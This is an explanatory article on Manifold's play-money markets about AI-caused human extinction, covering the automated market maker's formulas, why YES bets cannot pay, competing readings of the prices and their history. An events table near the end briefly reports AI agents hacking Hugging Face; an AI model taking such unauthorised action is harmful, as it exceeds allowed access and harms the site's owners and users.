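# Manifold's play-money markets on human extinction caused by AI

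## The extinction markets and how their prices are set

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet play money on questions that other users have written. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. Users buy and sell claims that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price of a claim serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Many of the questions are about elections, sport or new technology, and some are about personal matters, such as whether the person asking will get to the gym this week. A small number are about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity by a certain date, such as 2030, 2100 or, in one case, the year 3000.

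One of these markets, on the year 2100, stood at 14% in June 2026. People often quote such numbers as the probability of human extinction, but this reading is disputed, mainly because a trader who correctly bets on extinction will not be alive to collect. Much of the dispute depends on how Manifold sets prices and on the exact wording of each market's question.

### From question to resolution

Users bet in mana (Ṁ), the site's own currency. According to the April 2026 version of Manifold's FAQ, everyone starts with Ṁ1,000 for free and can earn more by trading well, making a prediction every day or referring friends. Users can also buy mana, but they cannot turn it back into cash. They still have some reason to want it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a betting experiment run on the site from December 2023 to April 2024, when a US dollar bought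 Ṁ100 and users could donate their winnings to charity at the same rate. The site also ranks users by monthly earnings and shows them accuracy scores. Rasooly and Rozzi think this matters to people who like being good at forecasting.

Anyone can open a market. The creator writes the question and the rules for settling it, picks an opening probability and a closing date, and pays a fee, all of which becomes the market's first liquidity (the mana available to trade against). Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, drew their samples from a list of 194,347 Manifold markets created since 2021. At least nine in ten of the markets they sampled opened at the default of 50%, so the first price usually carries no information. Creators may trade in their own markets, and did so in about 60% of those sampled.

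Traders buy YES or NO shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, and a NO share does the reverse. Because one YES share and one NO share together always pay Ṁ1, their prices add up to Ṁ1. When a YES share costs Ṁ0.14, Manifold displays a 14% chance and a NO share costs Ṁ0.86. At those prices, a YES buyer stands to gain Ṁ0.86 per share and a NO buyer Ṁ0.14. Traders can sell while the market is open, so one who buys YES at 10% and sells at 20% doubles their stake however the market resolves.

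Trading stops on the closing date, although the creator can reopen the market and set a later date. The market *resolves* when the creator declares the answer, and winners then receive their mana. Creators can use their own judgment, and Manifold says moderators overrule them only in exceptional circumstances. What counts as "wiping out humanity" therefore depends first on how a single user, who is often pseudonymous, interprets their own question.

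A market can also resolve N/A, which cancels it. Traders and liquidity providers get their mana back, and anyone who has already profited by selling shares loses that profit, even if this pushes their balance below zero. Only moderators and staff can resolve a market N/A. The FAQ tells creators not to open markets that rely on this, though one of the best-known extinction markets does.

### How a bet moves the price

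A trader on Manifold does not need to find somebody willing to take the other side. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, will trade with anyone. It holds a pool of *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares. The company's own account of the program, Manifold's *Maniswap*, goes through a purchase step by step. A trader who thinks the event likelier than the price implies hands over *x* mana for YES shares. The program converts the mana into *x* YES shares and *x* NO shares, which it can always do because a pair is worth exactly Ṁ1, and adds both lots to the pool. It then pays out YES shares from the pool until the product of the two holdings is back at its old value:

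(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn

Here *q* is the number of YES shares that the trader receives. Solving for it, as Rasooly and Rozzi do, gives

q = x(n + x + y) / (n + x)

and the price of the next YES share is

P = n / (y + n)

Buying YES removes YES shares from the pool and adds NO shares, so *P* rises. In Manifold's small example, the pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares, which gives a price of 40%. A bet of Ṁ1 on YES buys 2 YES shares, leaves 2 YES and 3 NO in the pool, and raises the price to 60%.

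The same bet does very different things in different markets. Take two that both opened at 50% and that traders have since pushed down to 10%, roughly where several of the extinction markets have traded. One opened with Ṁ1,000 of liquidity and the other with Ṁ30,000. The formula gives these results for a bet of Ṁ1,000, the sum that every new user gets for free:

| | Thin market (Ṁ1,000) | Deep market (Ṁ30,000) |
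|---|---|---|
| Pool at a price of 10% | 3,000 YES, 333 NO | 90,000 YES, 10,000 NO |
| Ṁ1,000 on YES buys | 3,250 shares | 9,182 shares |
| Price after the YES bet | 64% | 11.9% |
| Ṁ1,000 on NO buys instead | 1,083 shares | 1,110 shares |
| Price after the NO bet | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| Mana on NO needed to undo the YES bet | Ṁ2,250 | Ṁ8,182 |

In the thin market, a newcomer who bets their entire starting balance on YES raises the market's probability of extinction from about 10% to 64%. They pay an average of Ṁ0.31 per share, three times the price displayed before the bet, and the next trader who disagrees can buy NO shares at Ṁ0.36. In the deep market, the same bet moves the probability by less than two percentage points.

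The last row matters more for extinction markets than for most because their prices are low. In the deep market, pushing the price back down takes about eight times as much mana as pushing it up did, because offsetting each YES share bought at around Ṁ0.10 takes a NO share at around Ṁ0.90. A few people with modest stakes on YES can therefore tie up a lot of other people's mana on NO, and in a market that runs to 2100 it may stay tied up for a long time.

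Manifold's actual formula is slightly more general than the one above. A user called Pepe suggested it, as a fix for a waste in the simple version. Suppose a creator has Ṁ100 and wants to open at 33%. The simple rule can use 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares, and the other 50 NO shares sit idle. Maniswap instead holds constant the quantity

yᵖ · n¹⁻ᵖ

and sets the price at

P = pn / (pn + (1 − p)y)

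With *p* at one third, all 100 shares of each kind go into the pool. With *p* at one half, the rule reduces to the simple one, so the table holds for markets that opened at 50% and have had no liquidity added since. Eliza (2025), a Manifold user, confirms in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* that yes-or-no markets still ran on Maniswap in October 2025, and that the program adjusts *p* when somebody adds liquidity. Anyone can add liquidity, but nobody can take it out before the market resolves, so adding it to a market on the year 2100 is close to giving it away.

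A limit order can also keep a bet from moving the price. It is a standing offer to buy YES or NO at a stated price, and Manifold fills incoming bets from these offers before it turns to the market maker. Suppose somebody has left an order in the thin market to buy Ṁ9,000 of NO at 10%. The Ṁ1,000 bet on YES now meets that order, each side gets 10,000 shares, and the price stays at 10%. So a flat line on a price chart can mean that traders agree or that one person has placed a large order at that price. Limit orders are common. In the markets on outside events that Chen and colleagues sampled, roughly a quarter of purchases (averaged over markets, and leaving out the creator's own) filled one. Automated accounts placed nearly a fifth.

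The usual argument for treating the price as a probability rests on each trader's incentives. Rasooly and Rozzi prove that, under the simple formula, a trader who maximises expected utility will buy YES when her own probability is above the price, NO when it is below, and nothing when the two are equal. This holds even for a cautious trader, because a small enough bet at favourable odds is always worth making. The proof assumes that she values her winnings in both outcomes, which is reasonable for a market on an election but less so for one on extinction.

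Even where the assumption holds, the price need not settle at some average of what people believe. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated eleven traders with Ṁ100 each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%, facing a market maker with 1,000 shares of each kind. After the price settled at 50%, an outsider pushed it up to 55%. It came only about 40% of the way back, because the traders lacked the mana to do more. It returned further with more traders, and less far when traders took the price itself as evidence and shifted their beliefs towards it.

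Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on the live site supports the same conclusion. In each of 817 markets, they randomly bet YES, bet NO or did nothing, and where they bet, they moved the price by five percentage points. Other traders partly reversed these changes, mostly in the first week, but a difference between the groups was still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders. The average market in the sample had 27 traders and a total volume of Ṁ1,879, which is small compared with the busiest extinction market. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets due to resolve after 2025 because very long markets are less typical of what other platforms offer, though they acknowledge that such markets may be fairly easy to manipulate. The experiment therefore gives a reason to trust a market with hundreds of traders, but it provides no direct evidence about one that runs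 for decades.

### What the markets ask

The main extinction markets are these:

| Creator | Event | Deadline | How the market is to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Dillard | AI wipes out humanity | before 2100 | YES or NO |
| Martin Randall | AI wipes out humanity | before 2030 | YES or NO |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI wipes out humanity | by 2030 | N/A at the start of 2027, if people are still here |
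| jack | Humans go extinct from any cause | before 1 January 2030 | NO if one human is alive that day |
| Several users | AI wipes out humanity | 2040, 2060, 2080, 2150 | YES or NO |
| Nick Allen | AI wipes out humanity | 2200, 2300 and so on to 3000 | YES or NO |
| Lars Doucet | AI wipes out all biological life on Earth | before 2100 | YES or NO |

The 14% comes from Dillard's market. A third-party copy of Manifold's *Markets by James Dillard* from 12 June 2026 lists it as still open at that price, with 814 traders and a volume of Ṁ4.2 million (the copy prints a dollar sign, but the unit is mana). His next busiest market, on the 2026 basketball championship, had 266 traders and a volume of Ṁ197,000. Ordinary markets are far smaller. In the sample of outside events that Chen and colleagues use as their main benchmark, the median market had 12 traders besides its creator, who together bought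 Ṁ1,542 worth of shares, and it closed 33 days after it opened.

Many people have traded on the year 2100, by Manifold's standards. But the volume counts all trading since the market opened, including the same mana going in and out again, so it doesn't show how much mana supports the current price. That depends on the size of the pool and the open limit orders. No one has yet won or lost on the outcome itself. Dillard's traders will wait more than seventy years to learn whether they were right, while people who trade in one-month markets find out regularly.

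Randall and Yudkowsky ask practically the same question about 2030. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and one of the field's founders, is known for arguing that AI will very probably kill everyone, and his name may well attract traders who agree with him. His market was open by 27 September 2023, when it stood at 21%. That figure comes from another user's market, listed in Manifold's *Markets by Metastable*, on whether "Eliezer's AI doom market" will later exceed it. Randall's market runs until 2030, but Yudkowsky's is due to be cancelled three years earlier, so that traders bet on where its price will go in the meantime. Under the rules in the April 2026 FAQ, he cannot cancel it himself and needs a moderator or member of staff to do it.

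The markets for other years repeat the question with a new date. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck, who writes Manifold markets on smaller AI disasters, treats "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?" as typical and says there are lots of such markets. An extinction that AI caused in 2029 would count in every market of the series, while one in 2090 would count only in the markets for 2100 and later. Few people have traded on Allen's markets for 2200 and beyond, which probably also have small liquidity pools, so a single bet can determine the probability those markets display, as in the left-hand column of the first table.

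Other markets assume extinction and cover the details. Kendiukhov, in *AI Doom Markets*, lists several of his own, including one on how AI would cause extinction. When he wrote, the leading answer was a slow monopolisation of resources, followed by an engineered pandemic. He concedes that many of these markets have little liquidity and asks readers to add some. In multiple-choice markets the program keeps *p* fixed at one half, and Eliza works through a case in which adding Ṁ1,000 of liquidity raises the pool's value by only Ṁ377, with the rest lost. For now, the percentages in these markets carry little information.

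Of all the creators, jack defined extinction in the most detail. His market covers extinction from any cause, including AI and nuclear war, and resolves NO if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. The definition of a human comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting. A human is a biological creature who descends from the humans of about the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births from mothers, or who could have viable offspring with those humans. This excludes AI systems, genetically engineered beings of another species who grew up in artificial wombs, and "ems", which are minds copied from human brains into computers. The surviving human may be anywhere in the observable universe, provided that the people or entities then running Metaculus know of that human.

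The standard for YES is very demanding. The market would resolve NO if a catastrophe left a few thousand people alive, or even a single survivor in a bunker, provided that others learned of the survivor. If every human had been uploaded to a computer by 2030, the market should resolve YES, and jack points out in the comments that people who bet on extinction would then collect their winnings, assuming Manifold still existed. If humans died out without being uploaded, he says, YES would certainly be the intended answer, but he cannot promise that anyone will be able to enter it. Randall replied that jack could not guarantee a NO resolution either, since a lot might happen before 2030.

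## What the incentives predict when a YES bet cannot pay

Rasooly and Rozzi's proof does not cover a trader who will have no use for her winnings if she is right. AI Impacts' 2024 page on forecasts of human-level AI, *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, lists this problem as a general limitation of prediction markets. The effect on the price is harder to work out, because extinction also cancels the NO holder's loss and both traders could have used their mana elsewhere.

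Let *P* be the YES price and *T* the number of years until the market resolves. Suppose mana in other Manifold markets grows at a rate *r* per year, so that Ṁ1 becomes Ṁe^(rT) by then. That forgone growth is the opportunity cost of holding shares.

| | Cost today | If humanity survives | If humanity is extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One YES share | P | 0 | Ṁ1, with nobody to receive it |
| One NO share | 1 − P | Ṁ1 | 0, with nobody to mind the loss |
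| Ṁ1 in other bets | Ṁ1 | e^(rT) | e^(rT), with nobody to use it |

Now take a trader who holds her shares until the market resolves and values mana only while she is alive. She thinks extinction has probability *b*. Ṁ1 spent on NO buys 1/(1 − P) shares, each worth Ṁ1 to her if she survives. NO is the better use of her mana when

(1 − b) / (1 − P) > (1 − b) · e^(rT)

The factor 1 − b stands on both sides and cancels, which leaves

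1 − P < e^(−rT)

So she buys NO when a NO share costs less than e^(−rT), which is when the YES price is above 1 − e^(−rT). She never buys YES, because it pays nothing in the only outcome she cares about. Neither rule depends on her estimate of the extinction risk, so someone who puts it at 1% makes the same trades as someone who puts it at 90%.

The YES price at which NO becomes worth buying depends heavily on the deadline. Seen from mid-2026, it is:

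| Growth elsewhere (r) | Market ends at the start of 2030 | 2040 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 0.7% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 1% a year | 3.4% | 13% | 52% |
| 5% a year | 16% | 49% | 97% |
| 10% a year | 30% | 74% | 99.9% |

If traders want a return of 5% a year, they won't buy NO in a market on extinction before 2100 until the YES price passes about 97%. For a market on extinction before 2030, that threshold was about 22% in early 2025 and will fall to 5% by the start of 2029.

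A rate of 5% is a reasonable first guess for *r*. Polymarket, where people bet real money, ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Few people can have believed in YES, so the return on NO mostly reflects what traders wanted for tying up their money. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) puts that return at 5.5% a year. A skilled Manifold trader may well earn more in other markets, since the typical ordinary market closes about a month after it opens and she can reuse the same mana many times a year. Manifold's loans against shares, however, lower *r*.

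Dillard's market on 2100 does not fit these rules. NO bought at 86 in mid-2026 and held to the end grows by 16% in total, or about 0.2% a year. With 5% a year available elsewhere, nobody should buy NO at that price, and nobody should buy YES either. The derivation therefore predicts a wide band of prices in which nobody buys anything, rather than a price near zero. Within that band the price stays where it was last left, perhaps at the 50% where most Manifold markets open. People who already hold shares would all like to sell, YES holders at any price and NO holders at any YES price below 97%, and their sales push the price in opposite directions. Hundreds of people have traded in this market, so most of them presumably break at least one of the assumptions.

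### If one of the assumptions fails

The most obvious exception is resale, because a trader can profit from YES by selling at a higher price before the market resolves. If other bets grow at 5% a year, YES bought at Ṁ0.14 has to sell for about Ṁ0.147 a year later to match them, so the market price has to rise by 0.7 percentage points. NO bought at Ṁ0.86 has to sell for about Ṁ0.90, which requires the market price to fall by about 4 points. At low market prices, opportunity cost is higher for the NO trader, who ties up about six times as much mana per share in this example. The trader's opinion of AI still matters only through her guess about what other people will pay.

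Her own probability comes back if she can spend mana before the end on something she values, such as the donations to charity that Manifold allowed during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment. Buying NO now means giving up a certain benefit today for one that she receives only if humanity survives. Leaving growth aside, she pays 1 − P for a chance 1 − b of receiving Ṁ1, and this is worth it only if *P* is greater than *b*. YES still pays her nothing. In a market full of such people, NO buyers push the price down until it reaches the estimate of the least worried person who still has mana. (A prepaid wager such as the one in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) relies on the same fact, since the person who expects the end gets the money first.)

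A payout might also outlast biological humans, as it would in jack's market if everyone had been uploaded to computers. Suppose a trader thinks that a fraction *s* of possible extinctions would leave her uploaded and still able to use her account. Even with no opportunity cost, she should pay no more for YES than

bs / (1 − b + bs)

If she thinks extinction is as likely as survival and *s* is one in twenty, her limit is a little under 5%. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* describes the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for bets on tickets to a refuge, another payout that could survive a catastrophe. The tickets would be valuable in a disaster that some people live through, but of little use for a bet on complete extinction.

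### Four readings of the price

Many critics regard the price as a forecast with a bias towards NO. *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With* illustrates the bias with a die. A contract pays $1 on a roll of 4, 5 or 6, so it should cost $0.50. If a roll of 1 cancels all bets, the right price becomes $0.60, because only five rolls count and three of them win. In general, a trader whose bets lapse at extinction should pay the probability of the event *given that extinction doesn't happen*. For most events the difference is small. For extinction, that probability is zero, so everyone can buy NO. The essay suggests that this is a large part of why Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi offer no markets on extinction.

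The die example treats extinction as a refund. The essay concedes that a real bettor cannot use her stake while the bet is open, and it recommends betting with borrowed money, which she would have to repay only if the world goes on. This is the case in the derivation above where *r* is zero and NO is worth buying at any YES price above zero. When *r* is larger, a second bias works against the bias towards NO.

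Economists know the second bias from ordinary markets, where both sides can collect. Maresca (2026) reviews the theory in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* At a price of 14%, a trader who thinks the probability is 16% expects a return of 14% on YES, while one who thinks it is 12% expects only 2.3% on NO. If both have the same alternatives for their money, the NO trader leaves first as the deadline gets further away, and the price drifts up towards 50%. Page and Clemen found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions on Intrade, an early real-money site, where unlikely events were overpriced when the deadline was far off.

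Maresca measured the effect by having large language models trade in simulated markets, where he knew the true probabilities and could hold the available information constant. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found. It affected participation much more, with the models putting 75% of their wealth into the short markets and 17% into the long ones. Two years is much shorter than seventy-four, and language models may be more patient or more rational than Manifold's users. But the result suggests that a distant deadline may reduce participation more than it shifts the price. It also means that nobody can infer the size of the bias from the price, or even be sure of its direction, without knowing how traders value locked-up mana.

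Others think the price works as a mana-weighted poll. For ordinary markets this has a solid theory behind it. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) considers traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a rule for sizing bets known as Kelly betting. One with wealth *w* and belief *b* buys

w(b − P) / (P(1 − P))

YES shares, or that many NO shares if the result is negative. The two sides balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Take three traders:

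| Wealth | Belief in extinction | Stake at a price of 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Ṁ8,000 | 5% | Ṁ5,143 on NO |
| Ṁ1,000 | 20% | Ṁ70 on YES |
| Ṁ1,000 | 80% | Ṁ767 on YES |

Their simple average is 35%, but the market settles at 14% because the least worried of them is also the richest.

The result depends on how people size their bets. According to Maresca, the economist Charles Manski showed that prices only partly reveal average beliefs when traders are indifferent to risk. If everyone stakes all their mana on the side they favour, a price of 14% means that 14% of the mana belongs to people who put the probability of extinction above 14%, and the average belief could be anywhere between 2% and 26%.

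Extinction causes a more basic problem for the theory. A Kelly bettor who cares only about the surviving world bets as if *b* were zero, whatever she believes, so under the formula she puts all her wealth on NO. If everyone did this, the price would be zero. The price therefore works as a poll of traders' beliefs only if they bet as though both outcomes paid. The creator of *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed*, a Manifold market on the reasons for humanity's survival, accepted this and tried to run the market openly as a poll. Traders were to get all their bets back after about a week, and a moderator would reinstate the bets in 2060 if humanity had survived. Afterwards the creator doubted that the experiment had produced much insight.

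That creator also thought that prices in earlier markets of this kind partly reflected people "trading on other people's opinions in the short-term". On this view, traders were betting partly on the price at which they could resell their shares. One commenter preferred an earlier market of Yudkowsky's because it allowed this kind of trading. The commenter wrote that the market would never resolve, but that its price would keep moving as AI developed, so traders would continue to gain or lose.

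The market on Christ's return shows that the chance to resell shares can support a price that nobody believes is the true probability. *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year* (2025) proposes that people bought YES at 3% because they expected NO holders to later want cash for other bets, perhaps on an election, and to sell their NO shares in a hurry. That would raise the YES price, and early YES buyers could double their money. Something similar had happened in 2024, when the price of a Kamala Harris win in Kentucky rose from about 0.3% in late October to 1.5% on election day. A prominent Manifold trader who knew the biggest YES holders said their reasons were this strategy and Polymarket's rewards for providing liquidity. According to another commenter, traders on a play-money site suggested the same strategy in 1998, and it worked for some of them in 2002.

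Traders can also have a reason to move a market's price when another market takes bets on that price. Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket* reports that the lawyer Ted Frank traced a jump in a later market on Christ's return to a second market on whether the first market's price would pass 5%. Yudkowsky's extinction market also has a side market on its price.

Yudkowsky's market is due to be cancelled with an N/A resolution, which also reverses profits from selling. Someone who buys at 10% and sells at 20% can bet with the gain until 2027 but then loses it. NO holders only get their stake back, whereas in Randall's market NO still pays. If the lack of a YES payout holds prices down, Yudkowsky's market should therefore trade above Randall's. His fame could produce the same gap by attracting worried traders, and some traders may not know the N/A rule.

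The price could also reflect people buying YES to get others to worry, or to show that they mean what they say, since anyone who holds a YES share to the end loses mana to the other side. A commenter on the Christ essay suspected that many YES buyers in that market were "manifesting", or trying to change how seriously others took the idea. The essay rejects the explanation that people bought YES as a joke, because several of them had spent hundreds of dollars. That objection is much weaker on Manifold, where the free starting balance is enough to swing a thin market and was worth only $10 at the time of Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment. Sceptics can buy NO to show conviction in the same way, though NO shares cost more than YES shares when the market's probability is low.

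These accounts can all be partly true of the same market, but they lead to different expectations:

| Reading | Price level | Response to news | Who owns the shares | Effect of a later deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast biased towards NO | Below what traders believe, and near zero if locking up mana costs little | Smaller than the change in beliefs, since worried people still don't buy YES | Many NO holders waiting for a safe return, few YES holders | The bias weakens as NO buyers leave |
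| Mana-weighted poll | The average belief of people with mana | Moves when opinions move | Worried people hold YES and unworried people hold NO | Rises, because extinction by 2030 is also extinction by 2100 |
| Resale game | What traders expect others to pay | Quick, including to events that only change the demand for mana | Active traders who hold briefly and switch sides | Small until the deadline is near, when YES loses value |
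| Display of conviction | Whatever the most determined people will pay for | Weak | A few people who rarely sell | Small, because the message is about AI and not about a year |

The last column is of limited use because prices that rise with the deadline fit both a sincere poll and a set of markets where NO buyers have stopped betting on distant deadlines. Ownership and the response to changes in *r* should distinguish these readings better.

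### Whether play money weakens the bias

In an online discussion of one such market, a defender argued that the bias could not be large, because Manifold's currency isn't real money, so most people probably answer in good faith, and because the prices were close to the results of expert surveys. A critic replied that the defender was giving up everything that is supposed to make a market better than a survey. If people bet sincerely because they have little to gain, the market is a poll with strange weights. The defender replied that surveys, markets and forecasting sites all gave answers of around 5 to 10%, so none of them was likely to be badly wrong, but the critic thought this showed only that they were correlated.

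A member of Manifold's staff has defended these markets, arguing that with play money the wish to be right can outweigh the wish for profit, and that a market like this would never work with real money. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* makes a different argument, that people have a very strong incentive to give accurate information if it might help prevent the destruction of everything they value. But a trader who believes that higher prices will make governments act has the same incentive to exaggerate.

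The critic has the stronger argument about what kind of evidence the price is. Good faith can remove the bias towards NO, but it gives nobody a reason to spend a week researching the question or to bet a large sum when the price is wrong. It also doesn't stop profits and losses from changing how much influence each trader has on the price. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that in catastrophe markets generally, people who overestimate the risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens.

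The three Kelly bettors show how quickly this can happen. Suppose they bet in good faith, humanity survives and the market resolves NO. The richest trader now has Ṁ8,837 and the other two have Ṁ930 and Ṁ233. If all three then bet on the next deadline with the same beliefs as before, the price is 8% instead of 14%. Ordinary markets correct their prices this way, by moving money from traders who were wrong to traders who were right, and surviving to a deadline is some evidence against people who thought it unlikely. But no trader will ever see the money move to the YES bettors, because nobody would survive a YES outcome.

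Manifold's general record can't show whether its extinction markets are accurate either. The site advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That figure can include only resolved markets, and a market on human extinction can be counted only if it resolves NO.

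## How the prices have moved and whether they agree

One can check whether the extinction markets' prices have moved for sensible reasons, and whether prices on overlapping questions could all have been right at once, but nobody can check the prices against outcomes.

### The price record

People have quoted these prices in comments, articles and the titles of other markets. In order of date, the quotations give this history:

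| Date | Market | YES price |
|---|---|---|
| About June 2023 | AI, before 2030 (very probably Randall's) | 25% |
| Second half of 2023 | jack's, any cause, before 2030 | 14% |
| 27 September 2023 | Yudkowsky's, AI, by 2030 | 21% |
| Early 2025 | Yudkowsky's | 13% |
| Early 2025 | Randall's | 5% |
| Early 2025 | AI, before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 | 12–13% each |
| 12 June 2026 | Dillard's, AI, before 2100 | 14% |

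The 25% figure probably belongs to Randall's market rather than Yudkowsky's. A member of Manifold's staff gave it in reply to a critic, shortly after leading AI researchers and executives signed a public statement on extinction risk on 30 May 2023. The critic called the market "Will AI wipe out humanity before 2030", which is Randall's wording; Yudkowsky's question has "by". Neither person mentioned the early cancellation planned for Yudkowsky's market, though it would have mattered to the critic, who was complaining that YES could never pay. A comment by jack on his own Manifold market also fits. He wrote that he was not at all surprised to see its price below Randall's. Another comment there mentions "the next seven years", which dates the discussion to 2023, when jack's market stood at about 14%, so Randall's must have been fairly high that year. If the 25% belonged to Yudkowsky's market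 after all, its prices would run 25%, 21% and 13%, and Randall's market would have only one known price.

The figures for early 2025 all come from one undated comparison of disaster forecasts. Its author treats sweepcash, a Manifold currency that users could exchange for dollars, as still in use, and a reader's comment mentions the fall in technology shares in late January 2025, after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek went viral. The calculations below assume the figures date from 1 February 2025. An error of two months would change the results by about half a percentage point.

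The price record has large gaps. The opening prices of the 2100 market and the two 2030 markets are unknown, though most Manifold markets open at 50%. The 2100 market has no known price before early 2025. The 2030 markets have no known prices in the sixteen months before early 2025, and none since. A steady fall from 25% to 5% would look the same in this table as a fall to 2% followed by a partial recovery to 5%.

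Metastable's side market gives an indirect clue to the price of Yudkowsky's market in 2026. Its traders bet on whether that price will be above its September 2023 level of 21% in the third quarter of 2026. In June 2026 the side market stood at 12%, so Yudkowsky's price was probably well below 21%. It was probably not close to zero either. If traders expect the price, on average, to stay at its current level *p*, the chance that it will later exceed 21% can be at most *p*/0.21, because a higher chance would pull the average above *p*. For that chance to reach 12%, *p* has to be at least 2.5%. Only 21 people had traded in the side market, so even this wide range is uncertain.

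### How much of the fall is the passing of time

A market with a fixed deadline should normally get cheaper as the deadline approaches, because there is less time left for the event to happen. A falling price therefore doesn't show that traders have become more optimistic about AI. The simplest correction assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the price is P₀ with T₀ years to go, then with T₁ years to go it should be

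P₁ = 1 − (1 − P₀)^(T₁/T₀)

On 27 September 2023, 6.3 years before the start of 2030, a price of 21% corresponded to a risk of about 3.7% a year. If that yearly risk had stayed the same, the price should have fallen to 17% by February 2025, with 4.9 years left. The same calculation for Randall's market, starting from 25% in mid-June 2023, gives 19%.

| Date | Yudkowsky's at constant risk | Yudkowsky's actual price | Randall's at constant risk | Randall's actual price |
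|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | – | – | 25% | 25% |
| September 2023 | 21% | 21% | 24% | unknown |
| Early 2025 | 17% | 13% | 19% | 5% |
| June 2026 | 13% | unknown | 14% | unknown |

Both markets fell further than the passing of time would explain, Yudkowsky's by 4 points and Randall's by 14.

Even this probably gives the calendar too much credit. Time lowers the price only when humanity gets through a period that traders had thought dangerous. If they put the chance of extinction during that period at *D*, the price afterwards should be

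(P₀ − D) / (1 − D)

If the risk were constant, *D* would be about 5% for the sixteen months from September 2023. Few people, even among the very worried, can have thought that the AI systems of 2024 had a one in twenty chance of killing everyone. Most of those who expected extinction by 2030 expected it from later, more capable systems. With *D* at 1%, Yudkowsky's market should still have been at 20% in early 2025. *D* would have to be 9% to explain that market's whole fall to 13%, and 21% to explain the fall in Randall's market.

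Opinions may simply have changed, but traders' incentives could also explain the fall from 25% to 5% in Randall's market. When YES stood at 25%, a NO share cost Ṁ0.75 and holding it until 2030 would earn 4.5% a year, a little less than the 5.5% that NO holders earned on Polymarket's question about the return of Christ. When YES stood at 5%, NO cost Ṁ0.95 and earned only 1% a year. Traders who disregard the outcomes in which they are dead keep buying NO until its yield falls to what they can earn elsewhere. If that alternative return fell from about 4.5% to about 1%, these traders would have pushed the price from 25% to 5% without changing their minds about AI. A change in Manifold's loan terms could have had that effect. One large trader could also have moved the price for their own reasons.

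This explanation doesn't work for Yudkowsky's market, where NO holders only get their stake back. Its price fell less, but the fall is better evidence that traders changed their minds, or at least changed what they expected other traders to think.

At constant risk, the passing of time should have lowered the 2100 market's price by only 0.2 points between February 2025, when it was 12.5%, and June 2026. Instead the price rose by one or two points, assuming the earlier figure is also from Dillard's market. The rise could be a response to sixteen months of AI progress or the result of one person's bet. In the earlier example of a deep market, which opened with Ṁ30,000 of liquidity, it takes about Ṁ770 on YES to raise the price from 12.5% to 14%, less than Manifold gives each new user for free. The amount needed in Dillard's market depends on its pool and on any limit orders between those prices.

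### Prices around particular events

Comparing prices over a short period would avoid most of this difficulty, since at constant risk a market at 21% loses only about 0.1 points in two weeks. The obvious test is to take the price a week before and a week after an event that should have changed people's minds about AI. None of the known prices is close enough to such an event:

| Event | Date | Last known price before | First known price after |
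|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | none | 25% (before 2030), about June 2023 |
| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | none | 25% (before 2030), about June 2023 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills everyone in one of two endings | 3 April 2025 | 5%, 13% and 12–13%, early 2025 | 14% (before 2100), June 2026 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 16 September 2025 | the same | the same |
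| AI agents hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | July 2026 | 14% (before 2100), June 2026 | none |
| Resignation at Anthropic and calls for a slowdown | September 2026 | 14% (before 2100), June 2026 | none |

The table is weak evidence that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky's book had little lasting effect on the 2100 market. Both appeared between that market's last two readings, over which its price rose by one or two points, though something else could have cancelled out their effect. A larger effect would be more likely in the markets for 2030, because the *AI 2027* scenario takes place almost entirely before then, but neither 2030 market has a known price after publication.

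Even with daily prices, some of these events would be hard to test. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, and news of it leaked onto Manifold before its release. On 20 May 2023, a user who knew of the plans opened a market on whether a well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders without inside knowledge pushed the price down from 50% to about 10%, and by 23 May several people who had seen the letter were buying YES. The last big jump, from 59% to 92%, came 24 minutes before the Center announced the statement on Twitter. If the same people traded in the extinction markets, some of the news would have affected those prices before the start of a comparison beginning a week before the release.

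Price reactions to books are similarly hard to interpret. A Manifold market on who would endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* listed the book's publication date in advance, and Yudkowsky's views were already well known. Anyone who expected the book to raise the price of an extinction market could have bought YES months earlier. The price change on publication day would then reflect only whether the book did better or worse than traders expected.

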